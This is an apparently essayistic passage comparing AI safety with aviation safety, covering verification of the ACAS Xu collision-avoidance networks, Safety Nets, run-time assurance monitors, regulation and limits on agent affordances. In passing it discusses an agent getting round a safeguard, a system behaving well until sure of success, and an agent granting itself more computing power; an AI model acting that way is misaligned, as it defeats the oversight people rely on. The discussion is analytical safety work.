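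Deaths per passenger-kilometre took 50 years to fall by a factor of about a hundred, halving roughly every seven and a half years. Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, argues that AI safety is harder for two reasons. AI developers don't have 50 years, because a decade of progress in AI may be comparable to going from bicycles to spaceships. They also can't track a single outcome such as a safe landing, because a general system can go wrong in as many ways as human intelligence can.

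The scale of AI use partly makes up for the shortage of time. More than a billion people use AI, so developers can see more small failures in a week than airlines saw in decades. The variety of failures is harder to deal with. Aviation regulators could divide their limit among about a hundred faults because engineers can list most of the ways an aircraft's systems can fail. Nobody has a comparable list for a general-purpose model, so regulators can't divide a limit among its faults.

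Airlines also learned from accidents. But nobody could learn from an accident that killed everyone, so AI developers would have to learn from smaller failures with the same causes. Some smaller failures do have the same causes. For example, an agent that gets round a safeguard to finish a harmless task reveals the same weakness as one that does so to cause a disaster. But a system that behaved well until it was sure of success would give no such warning. Barak thinks humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence, in which case people could learn even from a very bad failure. Yudkowsky thinks nobody would survive the first serious mistake. So how much AI developers can rely on learning from accidents, as airlines did, depends heavily on who is right.

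### Whether safety measures make the first disaster worse

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, argue that preventing small failures may do harm. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't stop her from falling, so it is kinder to refuse. These three philosophers apply the same reasoning to AI, defining a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths:

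1. A failure will happen at some point.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be.
3. Safety measures delay the first failure, so AI will be more powerful when it happens.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

The argument's conclusion is that we shouldn't adopt safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle rather than a recommendation, but they find it surprisingly hard to refute.

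They defend the first premise by arguing that safety depends on fallible people and devices, and that it gets harder to improve the closer it is to perfect. They add that even if safety and danger were balanced on average, danger would sometimes outweigh safety by chance. But failure is certain only if the risk doesn't fall fast enough. If the chance of a disaster is 1 percent every year, one will eventually happen. If it starts at 1 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the chance that one ever happens is less than 10 percent, even though no year is perfectly safe. Their arguments give reason to doubt that the risk will fall that quickly, but they don't prove that it won't.

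The argument is also based only on the first failure. Suppose AI would cause disasters that killed 10,000 people this year, 20,000 next year and 40,000 the year after. A measure that prevented the first two would save 30,000 lives, even though the first disaster to occur would then be four times as deadly. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a terrorist plans to destroy a village, a town and a city, and we can save only the village. They agree that we should save it, but reply that AI may be different, because an early disaster might make later ones less likely, and because AI that seems safe may attract more funding and so bring the worst disaster sooner.

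So the case for letting a small disaster happen depends on people reacting to it strongly enough to prevent a large one. Cappelen and colleagues themselves undermine this assumption by arguing that institutions may apply lessons from failure too slowly to keep up with AI. They also call it somewhat naive to expect a more serious first failure to permanently stop the rise in AI capability, and expecting this of a milder failure would be at least as naive.

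Aviation is a useful test of the argument because safer aircraft did lead to larger ones. The first Comets carried about 40 passengers, and the largest airliners today can carry more than 500, so the worst possible crash is much deadlier. But deaths per passenger-kilometre fell about a hundredfold. Cappelen and colleagues accept that the benefits of air travel outweigh its occasional crashes, though they would worry more about a vehicle that carried millions of people.

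Their argument is strongest against measures that make a system seem safe enough for riskier work without limiting the damage it can do there. Anthropic made a similar point when it compared its best-behaved model to an experienced mountain guide. The argument is much weaker against measures that also limit the damage. Cappelen and colleagues give the example of handles fixed to the rock, which make the climb easier and give the climber something to grab as she falls. They concede that climbing with handles could be a great idea, even though she would probably fall from higher up.

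## Making learned systems safe by limiting what they can do

Testing alone can't show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, but some learned systems have so few inputs and outputs that engineers can check every case instead. Yao argues that no system can be both AI and safety-critical, because safety engineers have to list every way a system can fail, and people use AI only where they can't write such a list. The best-studied counterexample is a group of small neural networks for preventing collisions between aircraft.

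### A table too large for the aircraft

Large airliners carry a system that warns pilots when another aircraft comes too close and tells them to climb or descend. Its intended successor is ACAS X, a family of systems. One of these, ACAS Xu, is for unmanned aircraft and can also tell them to turn. Its developers modeled encounters between aircraft as a Markov decision process, the kind of model that Turner and colleagues used to study power. The developers computed in advance how good each instruction would be in each situation and stored the results in tables.

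ACAS Xu has seven inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they are no longer safely separated in height, and the system's previous instruction. Its five outputs for turns are the all-clear and orders to turn left or right at either 1.5 or 3 degrees per second.

*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) describes five lookup tables, one for each previous instruction. Each covers nearly 90 million situations, and together they take up several gigabytes. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that a recent flight management computer has only 512 megabytes of memory.

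Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained neural networks to imitate the table and found that the networks did as well as the table in simulated encounters. The version that later researchers studied has 45 networks, one for each combination of previous instruction and time until the aircraft lose their separation in height. Each network takes the remaining five inputs and has 300 internal units. All 45 fit in less than 3 megabytes.

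### Ten properties and ten days of computing

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tried to prove that these networks behave sensibly. The networks consist of ReLU units, each of which either passes on a signal or outputs zero. If we fix each unit's state, the network reduces to linear equations that a computer can solve quickly. But 300 units allow 2^300 combinations of states, or about 10^90.

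The Reluplex method avoids trying most combinations of unit states. It lets a unit's input and output disagree temporarily, then repairs the disagreements one at a time. It considers a unit's two states separately only after it has repaired that unit five times. Katz and colleagues often found that treating about a tenth of the units this way was enough to determine the states of all the others.

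They checked ten properties. One was that a network never gives the all-clear when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks they tested, in just under eight hours. Another property took 50 hours to check for a single network, and some runs reached their time limit without an answer. The completed runs took about ten days in total. For one property, Reluplex found a situation in which a network's output contradicted the table, so the researchers planned to retrain that network. The proofs were not fully guaranteed to be correct, because the software rounded its numbers.

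Katz and colleagues proved most of the properties for only some of the networks, and each property covers only certain situations. Boniol and colleagues later checked the same ten properties on the original tables and found that four failed in at least one table. Even with a faster solver, engineers would have to decide whether such a failure means the table is wrong or the property describes safe flying poorly.

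### From sensible instructions to safe flight

A network can give a sensible instruction in each situation and still steer an aircraft into a collision over several minutes. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) therefore analysed the networks together with the aircraft's motion. It assumed perfect sensors, instant turns, and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed, all of which favoured the system.

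Bak and Tran worked backwards from near-collisions, which they defined as two aircraft being less than 500 feet apart at the same height. They divided these into about 1.3 million groups, and for each group calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. They then checked whether the networks would have given the instruction that led to the near-collision, and repeated the process until the aircraft were out of range or no path remained. They rounded the networks' inputs to keep the number of cases finite. Whenever they found a path to a near-collision, they replayed it with the original networks.

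The method usually found a real failure in less than a minute. In one case, the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path when the networks turned it back. In another, the instruction switched from a gentle left turn to a sharp right turn seconds before the near-collision. The switch came as the measured direction of the intruder jumped from −180 to +180 degrees, which are the same direction but far apart as numbers.

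Random testing would probably have missed many of these failures. In Bak and Tran's simulations, near-collisions occurred about once in 21 million encounters when the aircraft were also changing height relative to each other.

They also proved that the version with rounded inputs never led to a near-collision when the aircraft's own speed was limited to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes. However, it covers only speeds above about 1,100 kilometres per hour, which is faster than airliners normally cruise. The original networks could fail at 964 feet per second, just below that range.

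Bak and Tran found these faults on the ground, so the failures don't support the claim that learned systems are impossible to check. The faults could be found because the networks were small and the physics was simple. The failures do show that engineers have to check the outcome people care about, which is whether the aircraft collide.

### A network with a list of its mistakes

Boniol and colleagues compared five of the networks with the tables. The networks' output matched the tables in 92 to 99 percent of situations where the tables prescribed no turn, but in only 57 to 70 percent of those where they prescribed one. Some of these mismatches may be harmless, such as a gentle left turn in place of a sharp one. But accuracy matters most when a turn is needed, and an average over all situations would hide the networks' lower accuracy there.

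A Safety Net corrects such mistakes without retraining the network. Christensen and colleagues ran their networks on every situation in the table and stored the correct instruction wherever a network got it wrong. In flight, the software first looks for the current situation in this list of exceptions, and uses the network only if the situation isn't there. They built one Safety Net for turns and another for climbs and descents:

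| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Situations checked | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Networks correct | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Memory for exceptions | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |

Both fit in a flight computer and respond in far less than the second available. A badly trained network would only make the list of exceptions longer. For these systems, in the situations the table covers, it is false that training and checking always leave some harmful freedoms unconstrained, which is premise 4 of the freedom argument.

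However, the guarantee covers only the points in the table, so the software has to round each real situation to the nearest one. It also ensures only that the system agrees with the table, including any mistakes in it. Christensen and colleagues also used simplified systems. Their network for turns assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second, and each of its parts covers about 54,000 situations. They estimate that the full ACAS Xu would need about 1.2 billion per part.

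Without any learning, Boniol and colleagues compressed the full tables for turns by converting each one into a diagram of yes-or-no questions in which identical branches are merged. Each diagram is less than 3 megabytes and reproduces every instruction exactly, but leaves out the scores the system needs when several aircraft are nearby.

Yao could use this result to argue that engineers don't need machine learning wherever they can list every case. That is a fair point about this application, but a neural network that chooses an aircraft's turns is still a learned system whose mistakes can kill people, so it is a counterexample to the claim that no system is both AI and safety-critical. The more serious limitation is that listing every exception works only where someone already has the right answers.

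### A trusted controller in reserve

Run-time assurance limits a learned controller without requiring a list of right answers. The controller runs the system only while the system stays within a safe envelope, a set of conditions from which a simple backup controller can always prevent harm. A monitor detects when the system is nearing the edge of the envelope and switches control to the backup in time.

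Suppose a learned controller drives a warehouse robot at up to 4 metres per second, and the robot's brakes slow it by 2 metres per second every second. Stopping from full speed takes v²/(2a) = 4²/(2 × 2) = 4 metres. If the monitor measures the distance to the nearest person ten times a second, the robot may travel another 0.4 metres before it brakes. The monitor therefore has to brake when a person standing still is 4.4 metres away. If people may walk towards the robot at 1.5 metres per second, the distance rises to about 7.6 metres. Engineers need to trust the sensor, the monitor and the brakes, but they don't need to know how the learned controller chooses its route.

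US Air Force F-16s have carried a similar system since 2014. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot hasn't reacted, the system pulls it up. The same arrangement can guard against mistakes by a learned controller. But the Boeing 737 MAX shows that an automatic system can also cause an accident if it acts on a false sensor reading and has too much power over the controls. The backup also needs a safe action to take, and an aircraft in flight can't just stop as a robot can.

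### What aviation regulators ask for

EASA, the European aviation regulator, published the second issue of its guidance on machine learning in 2024. The guidance extends the usual development process with steps for training a model and verifying what it has learned. Applicants have to show that the model behaves stably throughout its intended operating conditions, and to put a limit on how much worse it could do on new cases than on its training data. Christensen and colleagues say EASA accepts that statistical theory usually gives limits too loose to be useful for large networks. They argue that a Safety Net meets the requirement because someone has checked every case in its table.

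By August 2026 EASA had also proposed a third issue, which extends the guidance from machine learning to AI in general and was still open for consultation. The US Federal Aviation Administration has issued initial guidance, and an industry standard is in preparation. Engineers have shown that some learned systems, such as one that recognises runway signs, can meet conventional development standards up to the middle of aviation's five levels of criticality, but those methods aren't enough for more critical functions.

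*A cross-regional review of AI safety regulations in the commercial aviation industry* (Barr and Imroz, 2025) reports that EASA's first AI roadmap scheduled no guidance on fully autonomous machine learning until 2028. So regulators are starting with systems that assist people, and aviation offers no precedent yet for certifying a general agent.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Researchers sometimes describe artificial general intelligence as a combination of autonomy, generality and high intelligence. The aircraft networks are safe enough to consider because they don't combine all three, and developers can try to keep other systems safe by restricting any one of them. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins can outperform any biologist at that task but has no autonomy and little generality. A robotic lawnmower has autonomy but neither generality nor high intelligence. A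 self-driving car that outperformed every human driver would have autonomy and intelligence but could do little except drive.

Premise 1 of the freedom argument, that greater capability means a system can reach more outcomes, fails for a collision network as it did for the tumour detector. The network still has many courses of action, since choosing one of five outputs every second allows about 10^42 sequences in a minute. Engineers can check it because each output depends on only a few numbers and simple physics determines where each sequence leads.

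Restricting generality can remove dangerous abilities from an otherwise broad model. Developers can leave text about making pathogens out of the training data, or train a finished model to suppress what it knows. The model can then have general ability without a particular harmful one, but people who have its weights can often train the knowledge back in. Restricting intelligence means using a weaker model for work that doesn't need a stronger one. This is sensible for summarising a meeting, but it only keeps capability below the dangerous level and doesn't challenge the freedom argument's conclusion.

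The third option is to leave a model's intelligence alone and limit what it can affect. Stix and colleagues recommend first considering how the system will be deployed. An AI system that scans old documents for an army needs less caution than one that helps choose targets. The people in charge should then ask whether the task requires each affordance, and work out every action it would make possible. Access to cloud accounts, for example, could let an agent give itself more computing power. Permissions can then narrow the affordances that remain. Stix and colleagues would rule out some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

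Each of these limits works like a lock, so it can satisfy premise 3 (every harmful freedom needs a constraint) without anyone having to list the harmful actions.

### When an agent needs broad freedom

Many of the most valuable uses of AI need the freedom that these methods take away. An agent that negotiates with suppliers has to send messages, and almost any message could contain a lie or a confidential price. No one can calculate safe limits for honest negotiation as an engineer can calculate a braking distance, and there are far too many possible messages to cover with a list of exceptions.

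Developers can still limit some of the consequences. They can cap what the agent spends, require a person to sign contracts, and keep backups that the agent can't delete. Much of the possible damage would come through a few kinds of action that can be controlled this way. But a supplier may act on a false statement from the agent before anyone reviews it, and a backup can't restore the supplier's trust. Stix and colleagues add that more advanced systems may get around the limits in ways nobody foresaw.

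Competition also makes limits hard to keep. If one company has a person approve every order and its rival lets an agent place orders alone, the rival will usually be faster. Certification reduces this problem in aviation, because an airline can't gain an advantage by buying an uncertified airliner. Regulators could apply a similar rule to AI agents in power stations or hospitals. It would be much harder to apply to military systems, since no regulator has authority over rival states.

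Stix and colleagues also argue that once AI systems have enough ability and access to cause a loss of control, a loss of control will very probably happen, because nobody can rule out a malfunction in advance. Like the argument that an AI disaster is certain, this one fails if the risk falls quickly enough. It is still a good reason not to give an agent dangerous access just because it has behaved well so far.

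### Is there a trade-off between capability and safety?

The essay *There's probably a tradeoff between AI capability and safety* conjectures that for almost any goal, and almost any agent that achieves it safely, there is another agent that achieves more of it unsafely. The essay concludes that developers should find the line between safe and unsafe experiments and stay on the safe side. One commenter thinks the harder problem is a threshold, probably not far above average human ability, beyond which more and more agents are dangerous.

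The conjecture is plausible, but it doesn't imply that every improvement in capability reduces safety, or that the best safe agent is too weak to be useful. For almost any safe car there is a faster car that isn't safe, and people still buy safe cars that are fast enough. How much a system must give up to be safe depends on the task. In Christensen and colleagues' systems, exact agreement with the table increased memory use by about half for turns, but by a factor of about 155 for climbs and descents.

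Yao makes the stronger claim that in highly capable systems the gradients for capability and safety are "generally anti-aligned". A gradient is the direction of change in a network's weights that improves some measure fastest. Yao reasons that capability comes from learning broad patterns, while safety depends on sharp exceptions that broad patterns smooth over. The aircraft networks partly support this, since they learned the large all-clear regions well but did badly on the smaller regions where the aircraft should turn.

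But Yao only sketches the proof and doesn't calculate either gradient. Even if the two gradients conflict, developers can often improve both measures. Suppose a network has two weights, the gradient for capability is (1, 0) and the gradient for safety is (−0.5, 1). Following the capability gradient alone makes the system less safe. But a small step in the direction (0.5, 1) improves both, because its dot products with the two gradients, 0.5 and 0.75, are positive. Such a step exists unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions or one of them is zero. In practice, though, developers seldom have a measure of safety good enough to calculate its gradient.

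### Yao's three options

Yao concludes that AI developers have three options. They can limit the expressive power of their systems so that verification remains feasible. They can build more capable systems and accept "blind risk", relying on tests and monitoring instead of proof. Or they can develop new approaches in which safety is built in and doesn't depend on checking behaviour against a specification.

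The first option equates a model's expressive power with its freedom of action. Developers can instead keep a powerful model and verify only the part of the system that limits the model's effects, such as the brakes on the warehouse robot or a bank's cap on payments. Yao might count this as building safety in, but engineers have used such limits for decades, so the third option would then hardly be new.

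The second option is too broad, because it puts a company that releases an untested agent in the same category as the makers of airliner software, who also can't prove a failure rate. The makers of airliner software have decades of accident records and know a great deal about how the software works, so they aren't taking a blind risk. Developers of general agents know much less, but monitoring and experiments can narrow the gap.

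If we read the three options broadly enough to cover every choice, developers can combine them. The company with the negotiating agent could use a mathematically verified cap on payments, have a person sign the contracts, and test the agent for honesty. The cap would hold however clever the agent became. The tests could show only that the agent rarely lied in situations like those tested, and the company would have to decide whether that was good enough to let it talk to suppliers.
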